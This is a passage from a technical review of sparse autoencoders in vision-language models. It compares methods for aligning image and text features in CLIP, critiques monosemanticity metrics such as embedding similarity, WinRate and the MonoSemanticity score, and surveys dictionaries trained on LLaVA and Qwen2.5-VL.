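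The alignment penalty rewards merging, so a large enough weight $\beta$ can outweigh the lost accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' version of the penalty, which doesn't normalise the codes, merging the two directions above adds $0.25+0.25=0.5$ to the reconstruction loss and lowers the alignment term by $0.87\times0.87\,\beta=0.75\beta$. The total loss is therefore lower with two latents if $\beta$ is below about 0.67 and with one latent if it is above.

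Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli proposed a different penalty in 2026, the group-sparse loss. As Lee and colleagues describe it, it adds

$$\beta\sum_j\sqrt{\big(z^{\text{img}}_j\big)^2+\big(z^{\text{txt}}_j\big)^2}$$

for each image-text pair. If an image and its caption each activate a different latent at strength 1, the sum is 2. If they activate the same latent, it is only $\sqrt2$, or 1.41, so sharing is cheaper. But the penalty also grows with the latents' values. For the two directions with a cosine of 0.5, the loss favours separate latents up to a weight of about 0.65 and a merged latent between 0.65 and 1.22. Above that, the best solution is to leave both latents inactive and reconstruct nothing.

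Lee and colleagues avoid this trade-off by training a separate SAE for each modality and then matching the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. That pairing may leave out the highest single correlation. Suppose image latent A has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with two text latents, and image latent B has correlations of 0.7 and 0.1 with the same two. Taking the highest value first gives a total of $0.9+0.1=1.0$. The algorithm instead pairs A with the second text latent and B with the first, for a total of $0.8+0.7=1.5$. Lee and colleagues then renumber the text latents so that partners have the same index, which changes no direction and so can't affect reconstruction. The drawback is that every active latent gets a partner, even one for badly cropped photographs that has no counterpart in text.

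Another option, used in VL-SAE (2025), is to share one encoder across both modalities and give each its own decoder. In the example, a shared encoder direction $w$ gives a value of 0.87 for both modalities. The image decoder can turn this value back into $\phi$ and the text decoder can turn it into $\psi$, so one latent represents the concept in both modalities without loss. The concept then has one index but two directions, and an edit has to use the direction for the modality being edited.

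Even changing only the image side may help. The region penalty that Liao and colleagues added to their SAE for Qwen2.5-VL applies only to image patches, but images and text share the dictionary. At layer 5, the proportion of latents whose images and texts had consistent explanations rose by 4.3%. The researchers reason that a latent with a muddled set of image patches is also hard to match with a clear meaning in text. Language models wrote the explanations and judged their consistency, so this is less direct evidence than a retrieval test.

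### Comparing the methods

Lee and colleagues compared three of these methods on embeddings from the smaller CLIP model, using 2.8 million image-caption pairs for training. All the SAEs used TopK with 32 active latents, and every method had the same total number of parameters. They tested the alignment by computing the cosine similarity between the sparse codes of images and texts. This comparison works only if a concept has the same index in both modalities.

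| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Image-to-text Recall@1 | Text-to-image Recall@1 | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared SAE with alignment penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared SAE with group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

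Matching the features afterwards scored more than twice as high on retrieval as any other method and kept the lowest reconstruction error. The group-sparse loss was slightly better at zero-shot classification, but its reconstructions were worse. The alignment penalty didn't help. Its retrieval score was 4.7, with a spread of 1.9 points between runs, so the decline from 6.1 may not be real.

All of these results are poor compared with CLIP's. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of 60% for the unmodified model, more than twice the best result in the table. They also measured 71% for retrieval on COCO, but this figure isn't comparable to the 16.0% because they ranked only 256 candidates at a time, which makes the task much easier.

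Part of the gap comes from how the test compares codes. The similarity of two embeddings depends on every pair of latents with similar directions, which the bridge score measures, but the cosine between codes counts only latents with the same index. If a photograph activates "corgi" and its caption activates "dog", the embeddings can still be similar, but that pair adds nothing to the cosine between the codes. Low recall in this test therefore shows a mismatch between the codes, which can occur even if the SAE kept the information.

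The advantage of matching afterwards also shrinks in other settings. On the larger OpenCLIP model, it reached 27.4% in image-to-text retrieval, with a spread of 2.2 points, while an ordinary shared SAE reached 26.5% and was better at zero-shot classification (50.9% against 42.4%). On the smaller CLIP with 64 active latents, the group-sparse loss had a slightly higher image-to-text score (11.8% against 11.2%). Since the shared SAE on OpenCLIP retrieves the right caption for about a quarter of all images, it must have many latents that both modalities use, so the split between image and text features is far from complete in that model.

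Lee and colleagues tested steering on the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO. For each object, they found the text latent whose average activation differed most between captions that mention the object and captions that don't. They then added the direction of the matched image latent to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object. If steering works, the images nearest to the edited embedding should contain the object. Separate SAEs with matched latents did best on both ranking measures. Their latents also had higher MonoSemanticity scores, which measure the similarity of the inputs that activate a latent.

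Shared SAEs had more mixed results on artificial data. When the image and text directions were identical, a shared SAE recovered them better than separate SAEs. When they were slightly different, the shared SAE tended to merge them and made larger errors. According to the theory, this shouldn't happen when there are enough latents, and the shared SAE had 8,192 latents for 3,072 directions. Lee and colleagues point out that dead latents can reduce the number available. In practice, a shared SAE can merge different directions even when it has more latents than directions, and it can also use separate latents where one would do.

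### How much depends on the SAE

Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the alignment penalty had a large effect, and Lee and colleagues found that it had almost none. They used different kinds of SAE, and an appendix by Dhimoïla and colleagues shows how much this matters. It gives functional alignment for CLIP with six SAEs:

| Dictionary | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Matching pursuit | Matching pursuit with penalty |
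|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times the embedding size, 20 active latents | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.98 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 4.23 |
| 64 times the embedding size, 50 active latents | 1.71 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 2.71 | 1.13 | 2.69 |

Matching pursuit without the penalty has the lowest score in both rows, so the paper's main comparison starts from the SAE with the most severe split. In the larger dictionary, BatchTopK without the penalty does as well as matching pursuit with it. The embeddings are the same throughout, so the choice of SAE alone can change the ratio sixfold. This supports the view that a modality split in a dictionary comes partly from the SAE, and it weakens the case that the penalty is needed to find shared features.

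The weight of the penalty also matters. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the penalty had almost no effect at weights below 0.0001, and that latents active on every input appeared at weights above 0.001. These latents represent nothing, but they reduce the penalty because they raise the cosine between any two codes. The penalty compares only matching pairs, so it does not discourage this. The useful range of weights is narrow and may be different for other types of SAE. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the penalty changed the reconstruction error only from 0.090 to 0.091, as one would expect if its weight was too small for a TopK SAE. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the penalty in general.

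With normalised codes, merging two directions with a cosine of 0.5 lowers the total loss only if the penalty's weight is above 0.5, about 5,000 times the weight that Dhimoïla and colleagues used. If their training code averages the squared error over CLIP's 512 dimensions instead of summing it, the penalty counts for 512 times as much, but it could still merge only directions with a cosine above about 0.95. So the penalty probably affected the choice between dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well, such as one with separate latents for $\phi$ and $\psi$ and one with a shared latent for $w$ plus remainders. It probably didn't force different directions together. The large change in functional alignment would then be compatible with the distances that Lee and colleagues measured.

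A test without an SAE would help show how far the model's own image and text directions for a concept differ. COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object in its images, and its captions mention many of them. For each object, one could subtract the average embedding of images without it from the average embedding of images with it, do the same for captions, and take the cosine between the two resulting directions. Repeating this on two halves of the images would show how much of the gap between the directions is noise, and comparing objects would show whether the rest is the same for all of them.

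## Measuring whether a feature is monosemantic in images and text

A latent that is active on both photographs and captions can still be polysemantic. It might respond to dogs in photographs and cars in captions, or to several unrelated things in each. Dictionaries contain too many latents for people to inspect them all, so researchers have proposed automatic scores. Most of these scores are computed on one modality at a time, and some change for reasons that have little to do with monosemanticity.

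### Scoring a written explanation

The best-known automatic score, which Cunningham and colleagues later used for SAE latents, comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A language model writes a description of a neuron. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call this model the explainer. The score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations $a_t$ on new passages and the activations $p_t$ predicted from the description:

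$$\rho=\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)(p_t-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t(p_t-\bar p)^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron is active on two of eight tokens, both of them "dog". The description "dogs" predicts this perfectly and scores 1. If two of the other tokens are "cat" and "horse", the description "animals" wrongly predicts activity on them and scores 0.58. If the passages contain no other animals, "animals" also scores 1. The score therefore depends on whether the test passages include cases where a bad description would fail.

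OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had written and scored explanations for every neuron in GPT-2. The vast majority of these explanations scored poorly, and they were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations using the neuron's activations on them.

A neuron can be monosemantic despite a low score if the explainer missed a simple pattern. It can also be polysemantic despite a high score, because a description that names two concepts, such as "cellphones or rulers", could predict its activations perfectly.

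*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly. One test checked whether a neuron in GPT-2 XL is active on all text that refers to the concept in the explanation, and on no other text. Another checked whether the neuron plays the causal role that the explanation implies. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

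The method is also expensive. If each latent needs one request for a description and five for predictions, a dictionary the size of PatchSAE's (49,152 latents) needs almost 295,000 requests. Yan and colleagues object to this cost and point out that the method doesn't check whether a feature means the same thing in both modalities. A latent that responds to dogs in text and cars in photographs can still get a perfect score on text. Running the method separately on photographs wouldn't help, because the explainer would write "cars" and the latent would score well again.

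### Comparing a latent's top examples

Yan and colleagues replaced the language model with embedding models. They took the 20 images that most activate a feature and embedded them with a vision transformer that isn't part of CLIP. They did the same for the top 20 texts, using a sentence encoder. If a feature is monosemantic, its top examples should be more similar to each other than random examples are.

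Let $S^+_{ij}$ be the similarity between top examples $i$ and $j$, and $S^-_{ij}$ the similarity between two random examples. With $m$ examples of each kind, the embedding similarity is

$$I=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(\frac{S^+_{ij}}{S^-_{ij}}-1\right)$$

A feature whose top examples are no more alike than random ones should score about 0. If pairs of top examples have a similarity of 0.6 and random pairs have a similarity of 0.4, the score is 0.5.

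The scale depends on the embedding model. If random pairs have a similarity of 0.5, the score can't exceed 1, but if they have a similarity of 0.05, it can reach 19. This makes image and text scores hard to compare, so Yan and colleagues added WinRate, the share of comparisons in which the top pair is more similar:

$$W=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf 1\big[S^+_{ij}>S^-_{ij}\big]$$

For WinRate, chance is about 0.5. WinRate has a fixed range but ignores how much more similar the top pairs are than the random pairs. If all the random pairs have a similarity of 0.1, top pairs with a similarity of 0.3 and top pairs with a similarity of 0.9 both give a WinRate of 1.

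The researchers' third measure, modality fidelity, uses the groups from their Modality Dominance Score. It asks whether image-dominant features are more coherent on images than text-dominant features are, and the reverse for text:

$$F_{\text{img}}=M_{\text{img}}(\text{image-dominant})-M_{\text{img}}(\text{text-dominant})$$

$$F_{\text{txt}}=M_{\text{txt}}(\text{text-dominant})-M_{\text{txt}}(\text{image-dominant})$$

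$M$ is a group's average embedding similarity or WinRate. Yan and colleagues describe fidelity as cross-modality validation, but it never compares a feature's images with its texts. A dictionary could have high fidelity even if every feature responded to one thing in images and something unrelated in texts.

In a sparse code, a latent that is active only on images is zero on every caption, so its "top 20" captions are arbitrary and its text score will be near chance. This raises textual fidelity but lowers the dictionary's average text score. A dictionary with a severe modality split could therefore have a low average in both modalities, even if every latent is monosemantic in the modality it responds to.

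### Dividing by almost zero

Embedding similarity has a more basic problem, because two unrelated captions can have a similarity very close to zero. Twenty examples form 190 pairs. Suppose that 189 of them contribute 0.5 each. In the last pair, the top captions have a similarity of 0.3 and the random captions have a similarity of 0.002. That pair contributes

$$\frac{0.3}{0.002}-1=149$$

and raises the feature's score from 0.5 to 1.28. If the random similarity is −0.002 instead, the pair contributes −151 and the score falls to −0.30. A negligible change in two captions that have nothing to do with the feature has reversed the result.

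Averaging over more pairs may not solve this. If the random similarities are spread smoothly across zero, the ratio has no finite expected value, so its average may not converge as the sample grows. Subtracting the average random similarity instead of dividing by it would avoid the problem. WinRate also avoids it, so the two measures should at least agree before anyone relies on a gain in embedding similarity.

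They don't always agree, and the 2025 and 2026 versions of the study reach different conclusions about SAEs. In the version by Yan and colleagues from 2025, text similarity was 0.451 for CLIP's own features and 0.244 for SAE latents, so the SAE made the features less coherent. In the 2026 version, the SAE raised text similarity from 0.45 to 0.74. The table also includes the network that the researchers trained with the non-negative contrastive loss:

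| Measure | CLIP, both versions | SAE, 2025 | SAE, 2026 | Non-negative network, 2025 | Non-negative network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image similarity | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Text similarity | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Image WinRate | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Text WinRate | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

CLIP's figures are the same in both versions, which suggests that the researchers changed the SAE and the network but kept the measure. The 2026 gain in text similarity comes with a rise of only 0.02 in WinRate. Either a few very small denominators or a real improvement among pairs that already counted as wins could produce this pattern.

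On images, the SAE's similarity score rose in the 2026 version, but its WinRate fell below CLIP's. The main text of that version averages the two measures, giving 0.385 for the SAE and 0.380 for CLIP, which hides the disagreement between them. The best model for fidelity in both modalities also changed, from the SAE in the 2025 version to the non-negative network in the 2026 version. Yan and colleagues did not check their measures against human judgments, which they list as a limitation.

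### The MonoSemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduced the MonoSemanticity score, which uses all the images in a test set, weighted by how strongly they activate the latent. The score doesn't need random pairs or a fixed number of top examples.

1. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, embeds every image. The cosine between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$ is their similarity $s_{nm}$.
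2. For each latent, the researchers rescale the activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the results $\tilde a_n$.
3. Each pair of images gets the weight $\tilde a_n\tilde a_m$, which is large only if both images strongly activate the latent.
4. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

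For example, suppose a latent has values of 1 and 0.8 on two pictures of koalas and 0.1 on a picture of a lamp. The koala pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the lamp picture. The weights are 0.8 for the koala pair and 0.1 and 0.08 for the other two pairs, so the score is 0.738/0.98, or 0.75. If the latent had a value of 1 on the lamp picture, the score would be 0.35.

An earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* printed a different formula, which divided the weighted sum by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Under that formula, a sparse latent could never score well. If 10 of 1,000 images activate a latent fully, the others don't activate it at all, and the 10 have a similarity of 0.9, the score would be

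$$\frac{10\times9\times0.9}{1000\times999}=0.00008$$

The formula in the proceedings gives 0.9. Both versions report the same scores for CLIP, some as high as 1.00, which sparse latents couldn't reach without the normalisation. So the earlier formula was probably a mistake in the text, not in the experiments. The public repository, *sae for vlm*, has a script that computes the score.

The 50,000 validation images of ImageNet form about 1.25 billion pairs, but nobody has to compare them one by one. If $e_n$ is the embedding of image $n$, scaled to length one, then

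$$\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}=\frac12\left(\Big\lVert\sum_n\tilde a_n e_n\Big\rVert^2-\sum_n\tilde a_n^2\right)$$

A computer can therefore add up the weighted embeddings in a single pass over the images.

### Agreement with people

The researchers tested the score on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each question, people saw two grids, each with the 16 images that most activated one unit (a CLIP neuron or a latent from one of three SAEs), and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The study had 1,000 questions and 71 participants. Each question received three answers, and the majority answer was used.

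In the earlier version, people agreed with the score 79.0% of the time, from 55.7% for the closest pairs of scores to 93.5% for the most distant. The proceedings changed these figures to 82.8%, 56.6% and 100%. A table in the earlier appendix already contained results that match the later ones:

| Difference between the two scores | Questions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% |
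| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% |

The overall figure of 82.8% gives equal weight to all score differences from 0 to 0.9, but small differences are much more common in a real dictionary. For instance, the BatchTopK SAE with four times as many latents as neurons had an average score of 0.19 in CLIP's last layer, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Two random latents from this SAE differ by at most about 0.2 on average, and at that distance people agreed with the score roughly two times out of three, compared with 50% for guessing. The score separates very coherent latents from very incoherent ones well, but it isn't precise enough to rank typical latents.

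Agreement was almost the same when the researchers measured similarity with CLIP instead of DINOv2. But the question was about how similar the pictures look, which isn't quite the same as whether they share a concept. It also covered only the 16 strongest examples, so it couldn't show whether a latent responds to something else at lower strength.

### Wider dictionaries and sparser codes

All of CLIP's neurons scored about 0.01. The next table gives the results for Matryoshka SAEs trained on the last layer, with 20 active latents per image:

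| Latents per neuron | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Average score | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Worst score | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| R-squared | 66.8% | 71.6% | 74.1% | 76.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |

The researchers emphasise that the best score rises as the dictionary gets wider. It would tend to rise even if the latents didn't improve, because a wider dictionary has more chances to include an unusually high score. If every latent had a one in 1,000 chance of scoring above 0.9, a dictionary of 768 latents would have about a 54% chance of containing at least one that did, while a dictionary of 49,152 would contain about 49 on average.

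The average score doesn't have this problem. It rises until the dictionary has four latents per neuron, then falls, and is lower in the widest dictionary than in the narrowest. The number of high-scoring latents still increases with width. A wide dictionary is therefore useful if you can search it for good latents, but a latent picked at random from it is less likely to be coherent.

Very wide dictionaries also make individual scores less reliable. With 768 latents and 20 active per image, the average latent is active on about 1,300 of the 50,000 test images. With 49,152 latents, it is active on only about 23, and many latents must be active on fewer. If a latent is active on only two images, its score is based on a single pair. That score is almost 1 if the images are near-duplicates and may be below zero if they are unrelated. This could explain why the best and worst scores both become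 more extreme. Reporting the number of images each latent is active on beside its score would show which scores to trust.

Sparser codes gave higher scores but worse reconstructions:

| Active latents, $K$ | R-squared | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

According to the appendix, these SAEs had 16 latents per neuron, but the $K=20$ row matches the width results for the SAE with one latent per neuron.

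At $K=1$, the SAE represents each image with about one latent, so it sorts the images into groups. Each group contains similar images, so the score is high, but the code leaves out more than two thirds of the variation in CLIP's activations. The researchers chose $K=20$ as a compromise. A dictionary's score means little without its R-squared, because an SAE can score well by leaving out whatever is hard to describe with coherent latents.

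### Dense neurons and broad concepts

CLIP's neurons all have low and nearly identical scores. In the last layer, the average was 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. The scores would probably vary more if they measured how monosemantic each neuron is. They are probably so similar because the neurons are dense, meaning that they have a nonzero value on practically every image.

Suppose that a neuron's rescaled value is 1 on 10 koala pictures and 0.5 on 990 other pictures. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.0135. There are only 45 koala pairs, but 489,555 pairs contain no koala, and each of those has a weight of 0.25. The score is therefore 0.0138, about what it would be if the neuron responded equally to every picture. Subtracting 0.5 from every value would raise the score to 0.9, even though the neuron would still distinguish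 the same pictures.

The score can't show that neurons are polysemantic, because a dense neuron would score near 0.01 even if its strongest activations were all on one concept. But the SAE's advantage reflects more than sparsity. Latents in the narrowest Matryoshka SAE average 0.16, while latents active on a few random images would average 0.0135, so the SAE's latents must be active on images that resemble each other. A fairer comparison would set each neuron to zero except on the 2.6% of images that activate it most, to match how often the average latent in that SAE is active. Doing the same with random directions would show how much of the score comes from selecting strong activations in any direction.

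The baseline also depends on the encoder that measures similarity. With CLIP, neurons averaged 0.48 and the same SAE's latents averaged 0.59. The latents closed about 21% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, compared with 15% with DINOv2. A score of 0.5 would be excellent with DINOv2 but barely above the baseline with CLIP.

Broad concepts are harder to score fairly by average image similarity. A latent for "animal" is monosemantic, but a spider and a horse look very different, so it might score only 0.3. A polysemantic latent that responds to 10 koala pictures and 10 hockey pictures would score higher if the similarity were 0.9 within each group and 0 between them. Of its 190 pairs, 90 are within a group, so its average would be 0.43.

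An experiment with iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species, shows the same tendency. The researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE whose nested groups were sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. They took the top 16 images for each latent and measured how far down the tree of life the species in each pair still shared a group. The latents added last were the most specific, with an average depth of 4.06, compared with 3.33 for the first group. Their average MonoSemanticity score was also higher, at 0.24 compared with 0.06. The first latents may simply represent broader concepts, in which case the score penalises them for being general.

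*MonoLoss* (2026) turns the score into a training objective, on the grounds that the usual SAE losses encourage monosemanticity only indirectly. But training on the score could favour narrow latents over broad ones, and a high score would no longer be independent evidence of monosemanticity. Evaluating such a network would require at least scoring it with a different encoder from the one used in training, and preferably having people judge the latents.

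### Testing both modalities together

The proceedings mention that the MonoSemanticity score could be extended to text. The formula would stay the same, with a sentence encoder measuring the similarity between texts. Each modality would need its own baseline, and a latent active on only a few texts would need to count as untested rather than incoherent.

A latent can score well on images and on text separately without having one meaning. For example, a latent that responds to dogs in photographs and cars in captions could score 0.9 on both. A full test therefore needs evidence that the images that activate the latent are alike, that the texts are alike, and that both are about the same concept. None of the scores above measures whether the images and texts share a concept.

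One way to get it would be to compare texts with descriptions that people have written of the photographs, such as the captions in COCO. Let $\tilde a_n$ be the latent's rescaled value on photograph $n$, $\tilde b_m$ its rescaled value on text $m$, and $t_{nm}$ the similarity between the photograph's description and the text. The agreement between the modalities is then

$$C=\frac{\sum_{n,m}\tilde a_n\tilde b_m\,t_{nm}}{\sum_{n,m}\tilde a_n\tilde b_m}$$

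The texts should come from different photographs, so that no description is compared with itself. A baseline could combine the photographs of one latent with the texts of another. The latent for dogs in one modality and cars in the other would score near this baseline, and a latent for dogs in both would score well above it. Using CLIP to compare photographs with texts directly would be simpler but circular, because CLIP is the model under study.

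Descriptions leave out some details, so this measure would miss a latent for grainy photographs. Bills and colleagues' method could be adapted for such cases. A language model would describe the latent from only the texts that activate it, and a vision-language model would use that description to predict the latent's activations on photographs. If the predictions are accurate, and are also accurate when the texts and photographs are swapped, the latent probably has the same meaning in both. This would be slow, but researchers could reserve it for latents that pass the faster tests.

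Neither approach fully separates a concept from the things that usually appear with it. If a latent responds to dogs in photographs and leashes in captions, the descriptions will often mention both, which overstates their agreement. Testing the latent on photographs that contain only a dog or only a leash would show which of the two it responds to.

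## Finding features inside generative vision-language models

CLIP encodes an image and its caption as one vector each, so researchers can look for shared features by comparing the latents of the two vectors. LLaVA has no such pair, because its language model receives hundreds of image tokens along with the few text tokens of a question, and every token has its own activation vector at every layer.

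The language model processes tokens from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. When the image comes first, its tokens have the same activations whatever the user asks, while the question's tokens can pick up content from the image. If a user shows the model a dog and asks "What is this?", a "dog" latent may be active on the word "this", even though the evidence for a dog came from the image. So sorting latents by the kind of token that activates them, as researchers did for CLIP's embeddings, doesn't show whether the content came from the image or the text.

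Image content may also change form between layers. An image token's representation could start out unlike that of any word, come to resemble text about the same thing, and finally stop affecting the output because later tokens have already copied the relevant information. A dictionary trained at one layer captures only one of these stages.

### Three places to train a dictionary

A dictionary for the image encoder, such as PatchSAE, shows which visual features the language model could use. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* points out that such a dictionary doesn't show how the language model interprets those features.

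A dictionary for the projector's output describes what the language model actually receives. If the projector is a single matrix $W$, as in the first LLaVA, researchers can get this dictionary without training anything new. An SAE for the encoder reconstructs each patch vector as $b+z_1d_1+z_2d_2+\dots$, and multiplying by $W$ gives

$$W\hat h = Wb+z_1\,Wd_1+z_2\,Wd_2+\dots$$

Each latent keeps its value, and its direction becomes $Wd_i$. Comparing the lengths and angles of the new directions with the old ones would show which features the projector strengthens, weakens or merges. This shortcut fails for LLaVA-1.5 because its projector has a nonlinear step. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds sparsity into the connection itself, joining DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna through a sparse code that both modalities share. This creates a new connection, so it doesn't show how the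 connection in an existing model works.

Most studies have built dictionaries for the language model's own layers. These dictionaries can show how the model processes the image as it produces an answer.

### Early evidence from neurons and small dictionaries

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) used a single linear projection to connect an image encoder trained without captions to a language model trained only on text. The projection's outputs didn't translate directly into words that described the image. But neurons deeper in the language model responded to particular visual content and added related words to the residual stream, and switching these neurons off changed the captions. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so the neurons must have existed before the model received any image, and the projection had learned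 to produce inputs that activated them.

In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) decomposed activation vectors instead. They chose a word such as "dog", collected the model's activations for that word across many pictures, and learned a small dictionary of directions from them. They interpreted each direction from the pictures that activated it most and the words that the model's output matrix assigned to it. This grounds each concept in both images and text, but each dictionary covers only one word.

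### SAEs for the language model's layers

SAEs can cover many concepts at once. Three studies trained them on versions of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, with different language models. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used the version built on Llama 3, *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) used the one built on Vicuna, and *SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the one built on Mistral. *SAE-V* also studied Chameleon, a Meta model that has no projector. Chameleon converts an image into tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary, and it learned to process these together with text from the start.

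| Study | Language model | Layers | Training data | Latents | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 25 | 779,000 instruction-tuning examples | 131,072 | 256 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | 1.2 million captioned images | about 32,000 | 5 |
| Lou and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 16 | 100,000 samples of mixed images and text | 65,536 | 193 |
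| Lou and colleagues | Chameleon 7B | 8 | 100,000 samples of mixed images and text | 131,072 | 50 |

The dictionaries are effectively smaller than their stated sizes. Lou and colleagues found that only about 30,000 latents were ever active during training, whatever dictionary size they chose. Zhang and colleagues doubled their dictionary to 262,144 latents and saw no improvement in the loss.

To describe latents automatically, Zhang and colleagues took the five images with the highest average activation for each latent, blacked out everything except the most active patches, and asked a larger vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision 72B, what the visible parts had in common. Other software then outlined whatever the description named, and the researchers measured how well this area matched the active patches, using the same overlap score as *Network Dissection*. The score averaged 0.20 across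 5,000 latents, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Latents for materials scored highest (0.39) and latents for colours lowest (0.10).

The random baseline is very easy to beat. With 256 of 131,072 latents active per token, an average latent is active on about one of the 576 patches in a random picture, so it can hardly overlap with anything. The software also scored each description on the same five images that the larger model had used to write it. A better test would use new images, with descriptions swapped between latents as a control. The human check is more informative. Experts accepted 75% of a sample of 60 descriptions, while GPT-4o accepted 89% of a sample of 600, so GPT-4o probably accepted too many.

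Many of the latents represented simple visual properties such as shapes and textures. For a picture of a joyful scene, the latent for happiness ranked only 78th by activation, behind many of these. Latents with good descriptions also didn't always control the output. When the researchers raised the activations of 100 object latents on a plain white picture, only 11 changed what the model wrote.

Liao and colleagues trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL and found that asking a model to describe a latent by comparing several masked images at once often fails. In their two-step method, one model describes each masked image separately and another summarises the descriptions. At layer 5, this produced a description for 98.8% of latents, compared with 66.4% for direct comparison. These rates don't measure accuracy, because a method that always reported something in common would describe 100% of latents. One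 latent was active on pictures of Big Ben and on its name. Direct comparison found nothing in common between the pictures, while the two-step method described a tall, ornate clock tower with a pointed spire.

### Latents with one meaning in both modalities

Rajaram and colleagues had people judge whether latents have the same meaning in images and text. For each latent, raters saw examples from ten levels of activation, from weak to strong, separately for images and text. They wrote a description for each modality, or said they couldn't, and then decided whether the two descriptions matched. This is close to the full test that the automatic scores don't provide.

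Raters called a larger share of both latents and neurons multimodal in later layers. The SAE latents were only slightly more interpretable than the neurons, a much smaller advantage than Bricken and colleagues found for text. The samples were small, and their exact sizes are unclear because the appendix mentions 25 latents and 50 neurons but gives a total of 250 for the five layers. If raters saw 25 latents per layer, a share near one half would have a standard error of 10 percentage points.

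Liao and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison for a newer open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained dictionaries with 32 latents per neuron and 256 active latents per token, and used language models to judge whether the image and text descriptions agreed. The last two rows of the table show the share of all describable latents with an agreed meaning, calculated by multiplying their figures. The final row is for the SAE with their penalty for scattered image regions.

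| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents classed as multimodal | 77% | 77% | 68% | 66% |
| Share of these whose descriptions agree | 29% | 33% | 32% | 31% |
| Latents with an agreed meaning, ordinary SAE | 23% | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Latents with an agreed meaning, SAE with region penalty | 24% | 18% | 14% | 18% |

Most latents that respond to both modalities therefore seem to represent different things in each. One latent from the SAE with the penalty responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Another responds to city skylines in images and to Pomeranians in text. These are real examples of the problem illustrated by the hypothetical latent for dogs in photographs and cars in captions. A test on only one modality would miss the mismatch.

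The penalty increases agreement among multimodal latents, but it also makes many more latents specific to images. At three of the four layers, it reduces the share of all the dictionary's latents that have the same meaning in both modalities.

Liao and colleagues also don't find the rise with depth reported in *Line of Sight*. In their results, the share of features with an agreed meaning stays roughly level and is lowest at layer 20. The models may really differ, but one study relied on people and the other on language models, and the dictionaries and data differed too, so the trend needs to be tested on both models under the same conditions.

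### Choosing training data with latents

Lou and colleagues used their latents to select training examples. For each latent, they took the five text tokens and the five image tokens that activated it most, and averaged the cosines between their activation vectors:

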